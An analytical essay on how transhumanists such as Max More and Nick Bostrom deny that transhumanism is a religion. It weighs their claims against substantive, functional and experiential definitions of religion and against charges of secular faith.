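# How Max More, Nick Bostrom and other transhumanists deny that transhumanism is a religion

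## What the denials say, and who made them

Transhumanism is the view that it is possible and desirable to improve the human condition fundamentally through reason and technology. Its supporters hope to end ageing, raise human intelligence and give people far more control over their bodies and emotions. Many expect this to lead in time to "posthumans", beings without the biological limits of humans. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for a milder idea, in which man would remain man but realise new possibilities. The present movement began in California around 1990. Critics often call it a religion. Its leading writers reply that it is a philosophy of life, which may serve some of a religion's functions but involves no supernatural beliefs, faith, worship or promised paradise.

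Two philosophers wrote most of the texts in which that reply appears. Max More, who was born in Britain and moved to California in the late 1980s, led the Extropy Institute, the first transhumanist organisation. The institute's *Transhumanist FAQ*, from about 2003, gives the founding year as 1988, but other accounts put it in the early 1990s. "Extropy", a metaphorical opposite of entropy, means a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. More set out extropianism, his version of transhumanism, in the Extropian Principles from 1990 on and revised them several times.

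Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who later worked at Oxford, founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) with David Pearce in 1998. The WTA accepted transhumanists of all political views, whereas the Extropians strongly favoured free markets. The WTA, now called Humanity+, is the main transhumanist organisation. Bostrom was also the main writer of its Transhumanist FAQ.

### More's essay of 1990 and the Extropian Principles

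More gave "transhumanism" its current meaning in his 1990 essay "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy", published in the sixth issue of the magazine *Extropy*. He defined it as a class of philosophies that seek to guide people towards a posthuman condition. He wrote that it shared with humanism a respect for reason and science, a commitment to progress, and a valuing of existence in this life. Classifying transhumanism as a philosophy already amounts to denying that it is a religion.

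Religion was nonetheless one of the essay's main subjects. Some twenty years later, in the talk *Apotheosis and Perpetual Progress*, More recalled that he had "very explicitly" set transhumanism beside religion, agnosticism, atheism and the search for meaning. According to *The Subculture*, an account of the Extropians, More did not believe that science alone could get rid of religion, because religion also offers people meaning. If he was right, a secular philosophy meant to replace religion must also offer meaning, so transhumanism's likeness to religion was part of its design.

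More has said much the same himself. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (More 2013), he wrote that the 1990 essay explained how transhumanism, like humanism, can fulfil "some of the same functions as a religion" without appealing to a higher power, a supernatural entity or faith, and without "the other core features of religions". He wrote this summary after twenty-three years of hearing transhumanism called a religion, so he may have tidied his earlier position, but the Extropian Principles of the 1990s support his summary. They also show that his tone towards religion changed.

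More changed the opening paragraphs most when he revised *The Extropian Principles* from version 2.6 (1995) to version 3.0 (1998).

| Matter | Version 2.6 (1995) | Version 3.0 (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| The supernatural | "sees no grounds for belief in unknowable, supernatural forces externally controlling our destiny" | Favours values centred on human well-being "rather than on an external religious authority" |
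| The record of religions | They have given people meaning and purpose but have also "suppressed intelligence and stifled progress" | No such sentence |
| What the philosophy gives its followers | "an inspiring and uplifting meaning and direction to our lives" | "an inspiring and uplifting view of life" |
| What Extropians keep their distance from | "religious dogma" | "dogma, whether religious, political, or personal" |

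The 1995 wording is more hostile to religion than the 1998 wording, but it also makes the resemblance between Extropianism and religion clearer. Max More credits religions with supplying meaning and purpose but accuses them of holding back intelligence. He then offers Extropianism as a source of meaning and direction based on science and reason. A reader could fairly conclude that he wants it to fill the same role as religion. The 1998 wording drops both the accusation and the comparison, leaving an "uplifting view of life."

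The move from rejecting religious dogma to rejecting all dogma is smaller than it looks, because version 2.6 already stated that Extropians refuse to be chained by any dogma, "whether religious, political, or intellectual". In 1998, More kept his three complaints (blind faith, debasement of human worth, and systematic irrationality) word for word but directed them at all dogma.

In the body of version 3.0, More also prefers "technology to prayer", rejects revelation as a source of knowledge, and lists "afterlife", in quotation marks, among the fantasies that sustain an unfulfilling life. He says no one could pursue Extropian goals in a theocracy. His reading list includes *The Miracle of Theism*, in which the philosopher J. L. Mackie argues against the existence of God.

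More does not explain the new opening in version 3.0, but he also softened the document's politics in the same revision. In 1995 he had listed democracy, together with tribalism and feudalism, among the things society was evolving away from. In 1998 he wrote of an "open society" and allowed that Extropians could pursue their goals under many kinds of open social order. The milder language on religion looks like part of a general effort to sound less sectarian. More also added that the principles are "not presented as absolute truths or universal values" and are not final or unalterable. These disclaimers work as a denial too, since people do not usually attach them to a creed.

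### Bostrom, the WTA and the FAQ

More thanked "Nicholas Bostrom", among others, for comments on drafts of version 3.0. In July 1998 Bostrom posted to a mailing list a draft answer by another transhumanist, Henri Kluytmans, which said that transhumanism was neither a cult nor a religion, though it filled the same mental niche. Posting a draft for discussion doesn't imply agreement with it, so the post is weak evidence of Bostrom's own opinion at the time. It is better evidence that transhumanists, when they began to write a common statement, were ready to tell one another that transhumanism resembled a religion while denying that it was one.

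The statement from this work that critics and defenders cite most is in section 5.3 of Bostrom (2003), *The Transhumanist FAQ*, version 2.1: "While not a religion, transhumanism might serve a few of the same functions". Bostrom meant functions such as providing a sense of direction and purpose. He wrote that transhumanism differs from religion because transhumanists rely on reason, science and technology in this world and never on divine intervention.

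The title page names only Bostrom, with an asterisk pointing to an endnote on the document's history and contributors. More, citing the same text ten years later, gave its author as "Various". Both are fair, since Bostrom did most of the writing but many people contributed. The aim was a text that nearly all transhumanists could accept. Section 5.3 has more authority than any single author's essay because it records what a divided movement could agree to say in public. Writing for broad agreement also makes the wording harder to interpret, because "might" and "a few" may reflect either Bostrom's own caution or a compromise between people who wanted nothing to do with religion and people who belonged to one.

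The Extropy Institute published its own FAQ at about the same time. Two of its questions, why some journalists refer to technology as "the new religion" and what views transhumanists have about religion, have no answers. Many others, for example on resource limits, are also unanswered, so the institute probably left these two blank because the FAQ was unfinished, not out of embarrassment.

In the answers he wrote himself, More worried less about the word "religion" than about dogma. He explained that he and his colleagues had stopped using the term "Extropianism" partly because "isms" can be dangerous when their holders treat them as complete and final truth. He thought that practically all forms of transhumanism had so far avoided this, but he admitted that some individual transhumanists "may well be dogmatic". He thereby distinguished what the philosophy recommends from how its followers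 behave, which matters for the later argument about faith.

More's writing often included phrases such as "extropy seeks" and "extropy questions", which could make readers wonder whether extropy was some kind of cosmic agent. More (2003) opened *Principles of Extropy*, the successor to the Extropian Principles, with a note that the word does not refer to "a real entity or force" and is only a metaphor for what contributes to human flourishing.

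In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Bostrom writes that transhumanism has "roots in rational humanism". He presents the Enlightenment's belief in human rationality and science as a tradition that continues today, with Kant's 1784 essay as its classic statement. This ancestry makes it more plausible that transhumanism is a secular philosophy, but it does not prove it, because Auguste Comte drew on much the same tradition in nineteenth-century France and founded a Religion of Humanity with its own priests and calendar.

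### From 2013 to the present

More gave his most careful classification of transhumanism in the 2013 essay that opened *The Transhumanist Reader*, a collection he edited with Natasha Vita-More. He grouped transhumanism with secular humanism and Confucianism, as a worldview with practical consequences for living and no supernatural basis. He called this kind of worldview a "eupraxsophy", the secular humanist Paul Kurtz's term for a non-religious philosophy of life that guides conduct by reason and science. Confucianism is an awkward example, since scholars have long argued over whether it is a religion.

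The essay exists in two versions, which define eupraxsophy differently. In the book, More explains it as a philosophy that rejects "faith, worship, and the supernatural". On the Humanity+ website, he uses a longer definition, in which a eupraxsophy relies on logic, observation and science in place of "faith, mysticism or revelation". The printed version thus plainly denies that transhumanists worship anything. The online definition doesn't mention worship, and all three things it rejects are ways of coming to believe something.

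In the talk that looked back on his 1990 essay, More told his audience that twenty years earlier he would probably have said "keep religion out of transhumanism", but that he now saw the two as compatible and the mixture as not even undesirable. He also said that transhumanism has "clear spiritual elements", by which he meant a concern with the values that give life meaning. He still described himself as an atheist about the traditional Christian God. His denial has therefore narrowed to the claim that transhumanism is not itself a religion, and he no longer suggests that a transhumanist cannot have one.

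Humanity+ still has the 2013 essay on its site. Humanity+'s *The Transhumanist Manifesto* calls transhumanism the first "philosophy and worldview" to proclaim publicly the need to eradicate disease. The word "philosophy" is consistent with the position More has held since 1990, but "worldview" supports the denial less, because every religion is also a worldview.

Critics still call transhumanism a religion. In September 2025 the journalist Matt Taibbi published *On the "Ersatz Religion" of Transhumanism* (Taibbi, 2025), an interview in which the physician Aaron Kheriaty applied that phrase to the movement. More replied the next day in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, with "More Misrepresentations of Transhumanism". Academics have made the charge too. In the journal *Zygon*, Horváth (2026) argued that present technological conditions have produced a "technognostic form of religiosity",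 which combines belief in human technological power with a religiously motivated hope for transcendence.

### Three grounds and one concession

More wrote in 2013 that a eupraxsophy rejects faith, worship and the supernatural. Transhumanist authors usually treat these three claims as one, but each needs its own evidence, and one could be false even if the others were true.

Transhumanists say they believe in nothing supernatural, which is a claim about the content of their beliefs. This is the oldest and most consistent part of their denial that transhumanism is a religion, appearing in the Principles of 1995, the FAQ of 2003 and the essay of 2013. They also say that transhumanism involves no faith, which is a claim about how people hold their beliefs. More argued this most strongly in 1998, when he described faith in a better future as confidence that an outside force, "whether God, State,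 or even extraterrestrials", will solve humanity's problems. Someone could believe in no god and still have that kind of faith in the state or in technology.

Some denials rest on the absence of worship and of a promised paradise. The plainest statement about worship is in a 2013 article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that Bostrom helped to found. Its author, who was neither More nor Bostrom, wrote that transhumanists do not spend Sunday mornings "chanting praises to the Glory of Man". On paradise, More had long contrasted endless improvement with "static utopia". In *H+: True Transhumanism* he dismissed the "Idol of Paradise" that the philosopher Don Ihde had attributed to transhumanists as closer to a straw man than to an accurate criticism. Other defenders are less guarded. In *Is Transhumanism A Religion?*, Messerly (2018) denied that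 it is one, yet wrote of "creating a heaven on earth" and granted that transhumanists and believers both want infinite being, consciousness and bliss.

More, Kluytmans and Bostrom all concede that transhumanism does some of what religion does. More made this concession part of the project in 1990 and put it in print in 1995, when he offered meaning and direction from a source other than religion. Kluytmans granted in 1998 that transhumanism and religion share a mental niche, and in 2003 Bostrom granted transhumanism "a few of the same functions" as religion. How much they concede varies with the speaker and the occasion. The concession is smallest in the FAQ, which had to represent all transhumanists, and largest in More's interview with the magazine *Inverse*. Carmichael introduced that interview with More's view that transhumanists can keep all the benefits of religion, lose some of its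 drawbacks and leave out the supernatural.

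## Does having no supernatural beliefs settle the question?

The claim that transhumanists believe in nothing supernatural supports their denial by way of a short argument:

1. Every religion involves belief in something supernatural.
2. Transhumanism involves no such belief.
3. So transhumanism is not a religion.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Most academic critics reject premise 1, the weaker of the two, and hold that people can have a religion without gods or spirits. Others reject premise 2, arguing that transhumanists have brought back the soul and the creator in technical language.

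### Does every religion involve the supernatural?

Scholars define religion in two main ways. Substantive definitions identify religions by what their followers believe in, typically gods or other supernatural beings. Functional definitions identify religions by what they do for people, such as providing meaning, direction or a community. Premise 1 is true on some substantive definitions and false on all functional ones.

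The simplest substantive definition comes from the anthropologist Edward Tylor, who in 1871 defined religion as "belief in spiritual beings". Transhumanism doesn't meet this definition, but neither do some kinds of Buddhism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion*, the philosopher Kevin Schilbrack describes how scholars responded. The anthropologist Melford Spiro kept Tylor's approach and concluded that Theravada Buddhism is not a religion. Many others widened the definition to include impersonal realities such as karma or the Dao. Schilbrack suggests that religions concern the "superempirical", meaning things that are neither empirical nor the product of anything empirical.

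He chose this wording to include Allah and the Dao but exclude nations and economies. It also excludes the superintelligent machines and posthumans that transhumanists expect, because engineers would have to build them out of ordinary matter. Transhumanists can therefore replace "supernatural" with "superempirical" in both premises and reach the same conclusion without implying that Buddhism is not a religion.

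No such repair helps against a functional definition of religion. The theologian Paul Tillich defined religion in 1957 as whatever dominant concern organises a person's values. By that definition, someone who arranges their whole life around escaping death through technology has a religion, while someone who merely agrees with Bostrom does not. The sociologist Émile Durkheim defined it in 1912 as whatever system of practices unites people into a single moral community. This definition suits transhumanism less well, because transhumanists hardly form such a community. By More's account, they include libertarians and liberal democrats, utilitarians and believers in virtue ethics, and their consensus does not extend beyond the claim that radical change is possible and desirable.

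### Nine marks of religion

Some scholars identify religions by how many features they share with well-known religions, rather than by a single defining feature. Jordan (2006) used a list of nine such features in *Apologia for Transhumanist Religion*, which he wrote to encourage transhumanists to design their own religions. The article appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies publishes.

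Jordan credited the list to a 2005 encyclopedia entry by G. D. Alles, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Concept of Religion* trace it to the philosopher William Alston, who published it in 1967 in *The Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. In *Religião* (2024), a Portuguese translation of that entry, Alston states two of the marks more fully and strictly than Jordan does. He ties religious feelings to sacred objects, ritual and gods, and he expects a religious world view to give some idea of the world's overall purpose. Both additions make the marks harder for transhumanism to meet.

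| Mark | Does transhumanism have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Belief in supernatural beings | No | The "godlike" beings that transhumanists expect would be products of nature and technology. |
| 2. Sacred and profane objects | No | Transhumanists value technology as a means and set no objects apart as holy. |
| 3. Ritual focused on sacred objects | No | Cryonics, the freezing of the dead in hope of reviving them, comes closest, but Jordan himself says it is not a ritual. |
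| 4. A moral code sanctioned by gods | No | Transhumanists argue for their values on ordinary ethical grounds. |
| 5. Religious feelings | In part | Many feel awe at the future, but without sacred objects or gods. |
| 6. Prayer | No | They have nobody to pray to. |
| 7. A world view | In part | They share a broadly scientific picture of the world and of humanity's place in evolution, but most versions give the universe no purpose. |
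| 8. A life organised around the world view | In part | Some sign up for cryonics or work constantly at improving themselves. Others only hold the opinions. |
| 9. A social group bound together by all this | In part | They have organisations, conferences and mailing lists, but Jordan calls it "only the loosest form of society". |

Transhumanism thus lacks five of the nine marks and has the other four weakly. Alston set no threshold, because he thought the ordinary concept of religion has none. Something is a religion when it has enough of the marks to a sufficient degree, and three strong marks might count for more than four weak ones. His clearest cases, such as Roman Catholicism and Orthodox Judaism, have all nine strongly. He gave two series of increasingly doubtful cases, one from Catholicism to Unitarianism to humanism and the other from Hinayana Buddhism to communism. Transhumanism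 belongs at the doubtful end, close to humanism.

However, Alston's list is less neutral than it looks. Three of the marks mention gods, and three more concern sacred objects. A movement that rejects the supernatural therefore lacks the first three and will struggle to meet the others. Alston made no single mark necessary, but his list in effect restores Premise 1 by giving supernatural belief heavy weight.

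Jordan agreed with most of the "no" answers in the table but still concluded that transhumanism "could easily be analyzed as" a religion. He relied partly on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's definition of religion, which he shortened to whatever integrates a world view with a way of life. Any philosophy that people live by would count as a religion under this shortened version. Geertz's full definition also requires ritual or cultural performance that makes the world view feel real.

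To explain such disagreements, Alston imagined two people arguing over whether communism is a religion. Both start from Protestant Christianity as their model, but one cares most about its power to direct a person's life and the other about its personal God. Alston did not think their dispute was merely about words, because they share a concept and disagree about which parts of it matter most. They would disagree about transhumanism for the same reason.

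### Transhumanism as a secular faith

The intellectual historian Hava Tirosh-Samuelson is one of the most consistent scholarly defenders of the view that transhumanism is religious. In 2012 she argued in the journal *Zygon* that it is a "secularist faith". Horváth and Lovász (2026) set out her reasoning in *Transhumanist Religious Experience* before making their own case.

Tirosh-Samuelson accepted that transhumanists do without divine intervention, but she claimed that they have kept the story told by Western religion, in which history is heading for a final transformation and humans overcome death. In the transhumanist version, humans achieve this themselves, with technology. She also named Julian Huxley, who wrote of a "religion without revelation", as a religious ancestor of the movement. She classed transhumanism as a New Religious Movement, the scholarly term for what most people call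 a cult, drawing on Amarnath Amarasingam, who had found that futurology has charismatic leaders, authoritative texts and a fairly complete vision of salvation.

The argument from ancestry is weak. According to More, the present movement coined the word "transhumanism" independently, and Huxley's use of it came to light only years later. The parallel with salvation is stronger, but it fits some transhumanists much better than others. Tirosh-Samuelson distinguished those who want to enhance people in the present from those who look forward to immortality inside computers, and she called the second group's thought "saturated with religious themes". Horváth and Lovász point out a tension in the cult comparison. New Religious Movements are supposed to be small and esoteric, yet Tirosh-Samuelson quotes with approval a description of the movement's ideas as a "technoreligion for the masses".

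Horváth and Lovász define religion by experience instead of doctrine, following the psychologist and philosopher William James. In 1902 James described religion as the feelings, acts and experiences of individuals in relation to whatever they consider divine. He listed four features of mystical experience: people cannot put it into words, they feel that they have learned something from it, it soon passes, and while it lasts they feel in the grip of something outside themselves. He judged such experiences by their effects on a person's life and cared little about their causes, and he took seriously even what he had felt after inhaling nitrous oxide.

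Horváth and Lovász infer that virtual reality, brain implants or psychedelic drugs might produce real religious experiences. They conclude that transhumanism can function as a religion insofar as it leads to such experiences. This claim is more cautious than their abstract, where they say they will argue for considering transhumanism a religion.

Their evidence gives little support even to the cautious version. Their most striking example is a Mormon transhumanist who, after a medical emergency in childbirth, felt love and gratitude towards the machines that had kept mother and son alive. But this person's sense of the divine may well have come from Mormonism. Horváth and Lovász offer no comparable testimony from atheist transhumanists, and they call for more research. It is also unclear why such experiences would support calling transhumanism a religion, since a headset or a drug could give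 a mystical experience to someone who had never heard of transhumanism.

Defenders of transhumanism have a good general reply to functional arguments, which is that the same arguments would make too many other things religions. Scholars have used functional definitions to classify capitalism, nationalism and Marxism as religions, and Schilbrack adds white supremacy, anti-racism and celebrity fandom. Alston complained that one broad definition would cover a man's attitude to his wife, his vocation and in many cases his sport. Secular humanism easily qualifies too. Calling transhumanism a religion in this sense therefore does not distinguish it from the secular philosophies that More compares it to. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Definition Of Religion* also warns that the more of social life scholars call religious, the less secularisation they will be able to see.

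Functional definitions are still useful despite this breadth. A sociologist who wants to know why people join transhumanist groups may learn a lot by comparing them with churches. But showing that transhumanism is a religion in the functional sense doesn't justify criticising its followers as if they believed in the supernatural. Critics who use "religion" as an accusation usually mean that a supposedly scientific movement rests on beliefs that science cannot support. They can't establish this by showing that transhumanism functions like a religion, and More and Bostrom had already conceded that it serves some of the same functions.

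### Is "eupraxsophy" a real category?

More applies Kurtz's term "eupraxsophy" to transhumanism. This helps his case if the term names a real category between religion and ordinary philosophy, and to some extent it does. By Alston's marks of religion, secular humanism and transhumanism are alike in having a world view, some guidance for living and a loose community, but no gods, ritual or prayer. Theories of knowledge or language normally come with neither guidance for living nor a community, so it makes sense to have a separate word for philosophies that have both.

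Scholars of religion already have a word, "quasi-religion", that they sometimes use for something with a few of the marks of religion but too few to qualify. Schilbrack thinks such cases may be the most interesting ones to compare with religions. Kurtz's word "eupraxsophy" applies to many of the same things, but it stresses their difference from religion, while "quasi-religion" stresses the likeness. Choosing between the two words therefore adds no information about transhumanism.

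The word also can't serve as evidence that transhumanism is not a religion. Before applying it, More would have to show that transhumanism rejects faith, worship and the supernatural, and he could then use that as his evidence instead.

*El transhumanismo como eupraxsofía, última expresión de la gnosis moderna*, an article in the theological journal *Scripta Theologica*, accepts More's label of "eupraxsophy" but argues that openly secular transhumanism is an extreme version of modern gnosis. The ancient Gnostics believed that secret knowledge could free people from a defective material world. The article takes its framework from the German philosopher Eric Voegelin, who thought that modern utopian politics repeated this pattern. On that reading, More's refusal to recognise any transcendent order is itself a symptom of gnosis.

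This makes the charge very hard to test. If belief in God would make transhumanism religious and disbelief makes it gnostic, nothing transhumanists say about God could count in their favour. Horváth and Lovász make a related objection, that Voegelin-style explanations erase the differences between particular movements.

More's view of the body also fits poorly with the comparison to Gnosticism. In his talk to Mormon transhumanists, he said he had never heard a transhumanist say "I hate my body", and he called human bodies amazing devices that people should respect and look after. He wants to improve on them, which is compatible with thinking well of them.

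### Is transhumanism free of the supernatural?

Premise 2 rests on transhumanists' naturalism, the view that the world contains no supernatural forces and that science is the best way to understand it. The Transhumanist FAQ bases its rejection of supernatural forces on the lack of hard evidence for them "at the moment". A transhumanist could therefore accept the supernatural if good evidence turned up, and remain a transhumanist. Similarly, More writes that rationalism is a way of acquiring knowledge and does not determine what that knowledge will contain. He adds that a transhumanist can in principle hold religious beliefs, and some do.

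So premise 2 is true only if it means that transhumanism requires no supernatural belief, since some transhumanists do hold such beliefs. This weaker claim is enough for the argument, because premise 1 is about what a religion teaches, not everything its members believe. But two ideas popular among transhumanists make even the weaker claim harder to defend.

#### Mind uploading

Mind uploading is the hypothetical process of scanning a brain in enough detail to run the same mind on a computer. Some critics, including Tirosh-Samuelson, think this commits transhumanists to dualism, the view that mind and body are separate things, because whatever could leave the body behind would be a lot like a soul.

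More replies that such critics have confused dualism with functionalism. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Pain, for instance, is the state that results from injury and leads to distress and avoidance. Anything with parts that play the right roles could have the state, whether the parts are neurons or silicon. More argues that if someone's neurons were gradually replaced with synthetic parts that did the same work, the same mind might persist in a brain that was no longer biological. That mind would still always need a physical medium, whereas a soul is supposed to be able to exist without one.

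This is a good answer to the charge of dualism, but it leaves open whether an upload would be the original person. Functionalism implies only that an accurate upload would have a mind like the original person's. If a technician made two uploads from one scan, both would remember the same childhood, but they would be two people, so they could not both be the original. Anyone who expects to survive by uploading therefore needs a theory of personal identity on which a continuing pattern is enough. More acknowledges that transhumanists have long debated such theories and that a few think the self is tied to its present human form.

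The theory that a person is a pattern may be false, but it involves nothing supernatural. Some transhumanists describe it in religious language. Jordan proposed redefining the soul "along informational lines", and he quoted the inventor Ray Kurzweil on the "transcendent power of our pattern". An uploaded pattern would also serve one of the soul's traditional functions, carrying a person past the death of the body. But this is again a similarity of function, so it doesn't undermine premise 2.

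#### The simulation argument

Bostrom's simulation argument of 2003 is the harder case, because it allows for a creator. Bostrom assumes that a very advanced civilisation could run computer simulations of whole worlds, with conscious people in them. If one civilisation in a hundred became that advanced, and each of these ran a million simulated histories as populous as a real one, simulated people would outnumber unsimulated people by ten thousand to one. Someone with no other evidence should then think they are probably simulated.

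Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations like ours reach the stage where they could run such simulations, almost none of those that do want to run them, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. Max More, who reports that Bostrom put the chance of the last at about 20 per cent, thought the figure was more or less arbitrary.

The people running the simulation would have designed our world, and they could change its laws or intervene in it at will. Whether that makes them supernatural depends on what "nature" means. They are outside nature if it means the universe we can observe, but part of it if it means everything that works by natural law, since they would be organisms or machines in a physical world of their own. Bostrom's argument depends on the wider meaning, because he infers that simulators might exist from what our own descendants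 might do with computers. Jordan noticed that humans could even be called the "supernatural" ones instead, because they would be artificial products of someone else's nature.

Schilbrack's term "superempirical" does not settle the question either. From inside the simulation, the simulators would seem to be superempirical, because we might never be able to observe them and nothing we can observe would have produced them. But in their own world they would be empirical beings, as we are in ours.

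More told his Mormon audience that the argument leaves room for "a certain kind of God". He was impressed that it reaches something like a theological conclusion by reasoning alone, and he admitted that nobody can disprove it. But he doubted the conclusion, for much the same reason he rejects the traditional Christian God. He expects civilisations to improve morally as they advance, so their members would disapprove of anyone who created a world with this much suffering. Even a human could think of improvements, he said, such as a brain that stops feeling pain after ten minutes of torture. His objection has force against a single benevolent simulator but less against a large population of simulators, since a few callous ones would be enough to create such a world, and More conceded that such people might exist.

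Even if simulators did count as supernatural, the simulation argument would not turn transhumanism into a religion. Transhumanism does not require anyone to accept the argument, and most of its goals, such as ending ageing, have nothing to do with it. Alston also observed that someone could believe in a divine ruler of the universe purely as a speculative hypothesis, without any effect on their feelings or attitudes, and he did not think that this would amount to religion. Most people who discuss the simulation argument treat it as this kind of hypothesis. The economist Robin Hanson is a partial exception. He advised anyone who might be living in a simulation to try to be interesting, so that whoever is running it does not switch them off, and More passed this advice on to his audience.

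## Is transhumanist confidence in the future a kind of faith?

Transhumanists could believe in nothing supernatural and still hold their hopes for the future on faith. Tirosh-Samuelson's phrase "secularist faith" implies that they hold such faith. Max More rejected this idea in the Extropian Principles, writing that "practical optimism and passive faith are incompatible". By practical optimism he meant expecting a better future because people will work to create it.

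### Practical optimism and passive faith

More argued roughly as follows:

1. People who have faith in a better future trust an outside power to bring it about.
2. They think of progress as a gift, so they wait for it and do not work for it.
3. In return for the gift they must believe firmly in the giver and plead with it, which makes them dogmatic.
4. Practical optimists expect to improve life through their own efforts, so they have to act, and to change their strategies when these fail.
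5. So practical optimism is not faith.

More uses "faith" here to mean both passive trust and fixed belief without evidence. He assumes that they go together, but people can have either without the other. A patient who lets a surgeon operate is passive, but may have excellent evidence that the surgeon is competent. A revolutionary who risks his life because he is certain his side will win is active, but might not change his mind whatever the evidence. Showing that transhumanists are active therefore rules out only passive trust.

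Many religions demand action too. The New Testament's Letter of James calls faith without works dead. The history of transhumanism in More's 2013 essay includes Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox philosopher whose Christianity called on humans to use science to conquer death and bring back everyone who had ever lived.

Some transhumanists, on the other hand, come close to passive trust. Bostrom defined a superintelligence in the Transhumanist FAQ as an intellect that radically outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He wrote that it might be the last invention humans need to make, because it could take over all further research. Someone who expects a superintelligence to abolish ageing, but does nothing to help build one, is waiting for a superior power to deliver progress as a gift. Max More counted hoping for rescue by extraterrestrials as faith,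 and hoping for rescue by a machine that other people will build is not very different.

More offered evidence for his optimism. In the Principles he pointed to faster scientific progress and rising living standards, and said that more researchers were working on ageing, computers and related subjects than in all previous history. He told Mormon transhumanists that progress is not constant, and gave Stalin and Hitler as examples of big steps back. But he was "a firm believer" that humanity had improved over the long run. These are ordinary reasons for expecting more progress, though they support forecasts for the next few decades better than those for the distant future.

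However, More also recommended optimism for its effects. He wanted positive expectations to fuel action and thought that living well required "dismissing gloom, defeatism, and negativism". If an expectation makes people work harder, that is a reason to encourage it, but not evidence that it is true. William James defended religious faith in a similar way, arguing that some things happen only if people first believe in them. This part of More's optimism is closer to religious faith than he allowed.

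### Pancritical rationalism

More's main safeguard against fixed belief is a theory of knowledge called pancritical rationalism, which he presented at the Extropy Institute's first conference. The philosopher William Bartley developed it from the work of Karl Popper. It is meant to solve a problem for anyone who claims to live by reason alone:

1. Rationalists have traditionally held that people should accept only beliefs they can justify.
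2. To justify one belief they have to appeal to another, which needs its own justification, and so on.
3. They have to stop somewhere, so they treat something as beyond question. In More's account, Descartes stopped at his "clear and distinct" idea of God, and many empiricists stopped at sense impressions.
4. A religious believer can then reply that rationalists have a faith too, since they accept their own starting point without justifying it.
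5. Bartley's solution was to give up justification. A rational person treats every belief as a conjecture, looks for criticisms of it, and keeps it only while it survives them.
6. The same goes for belief in reason, and for pancritical rationalism itself, so rationalists need not hold anything on faith.

Anyone who followed this method consistently would have no dogmas, but the method fits awkwardly with More's optimism. If nobody can justify any belief, More cannot say that history justifies expecting progress, only that this expectation has survived criticism better than its rivals. Forecasts about the distant future survive criticism fairly easily because nobody can test them yet.

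Not all transhumanists accept the theory. More acknowledges that a few follow the novelist Ayn Rand, who thought that knowledge rests on undeniable axioms. Others prefer some form of pragmatism. Transhumanists share a general commitment to reason, he says, and many also take a strong interest in the biases of human thinking.

A theory of how people should hold beliefs cannot show how they do hold them. Bostrom wrote in the FAQ that transhumanists want to find out where they are wrong and change their views accordingly. Cases in which they changed their views would be better evidence of this than the statement itself, which is easy to make.

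Some of More's revisions only improved the presentation. He told his Mormon audience that he had renamed the principle of "boundless expansion" because people thought it sounded like a plan to pave over the universe. He had also replaced "dynamic optimism" with "practical optimism", because the old name reminded some people of the self-help speaker Tony Robbins.

Transhumanists have changed their views on risk more substantially. Max More reports that they emphasised benefits in the movement's early days, but that by 2013 some were concentrating on the danger that AI or self-replicating machines could wipe out humanity. Smarter-than-human AI was one of the movement's central hopes, and Bostrom cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's optimistic work on it in the FAQ. Yudkowsky later argued that building such an AI would probably kill everyone.

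Max More leaves little room for transhumanists to give up their optimism. He writes that nobody can believe radical change is possible and desirable while also believing that "we are doomed to failure or disaster". This is a mistake, since people can think something is possible and good but still expect it not to happen. If transhumanists had to be optimists by definition, the movement could never become less optimistic, because anyone who lost hope would no longer count as a transhumanist.

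### Bostrom on Teilhard and Tipler

In 2005 Bostrom discussed two thinkers who had combined transhumanist themes with religious ones. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit theologian and palaeontologist, thought that evolution was heading towards a global consciousness. The physicist Frank Tipler developed a related idea. He argued that if the universe collapsed in a "Big Crunch", an advanced civilisation could use the energy of the collapse to carry out infinitely many computations. Tipler believed these could bring the dead back to life.

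Bostrom rejected Tipler's prediction because it requires a Big Crunch, and according to the cosmology of the time, the universe would keep expanding forever. He thought transhumanists should still ask about humanity's place in the world and its long-term fate, but without "wishful thinking or mysticism".

Tipler had used the language of physics to offer transhumanists eternal life and the resurrection of the dead, and Bostrom rejected his ideas on the evidence. This is how someone without faith should behave. But rejecting them was easy, because by Bostrom's account they had never caught on among transhumanists. A harder test would be to give up a belief that most transhumanists share, such as the expectation that superintelligence will arrive this century.

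### Do transhumanists believe that progress is inevitable?

In the FAQ, Bostrom called it "almost inevitable" that people would one day be able to become posthuman if they wished, provided that civilisation continued to prosper. Ten years later, More wrote that some transhumanists are attracted to "the iron logic of progress", often in the form of graphs, but that none believes in "genuine inevitability" of the kind often attributed to Hegel and Marx.

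These statements are compatible. Hegel and Marx are supposed to have thought that history would reach its destination whatever individuals chose to do. Bostrom allowed that humanity could fail completely through an "existential disaster", and he made reducing that risk a top priority, which would be pointless if success were certain. But making his claim conditional on continued prosperity also weakens it. A civilisation that prospers for long enough may well develop most of the technologies that are physically possible, but it is harder to say whether ours will prosper for that long.

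More's claim that no transhumanist believes in genuine inevitability is harder to defend. In *Transhumanism*, a doctoral dissertation on the movement's religious inheritance, Sherbert (2024) gives two counterexamples. One is Kurzweil, who expects 2045 to bring the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which smarter-than-human AI makes change very fast and hard to foresee. He divides history into six stages and calls the last, when the universe "wakes up", the universe's destiny. The other is the writer Simon Young, who thinks the human brain and biotechnology were inevitable results of evolution.

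Sherbert objects that evolution has no fixed destination, because nobody can know which traits a changing environment will favour. He also quotes the sociologist James Hughes, who wrote that transhumanists are torn between an "Enlightenment faith in inevitable progress" and their awareness that humanity might stagnate or die out. Hughes is a transhumanist himself and had no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem, so his testimony counts for more than a hostile critic's would.

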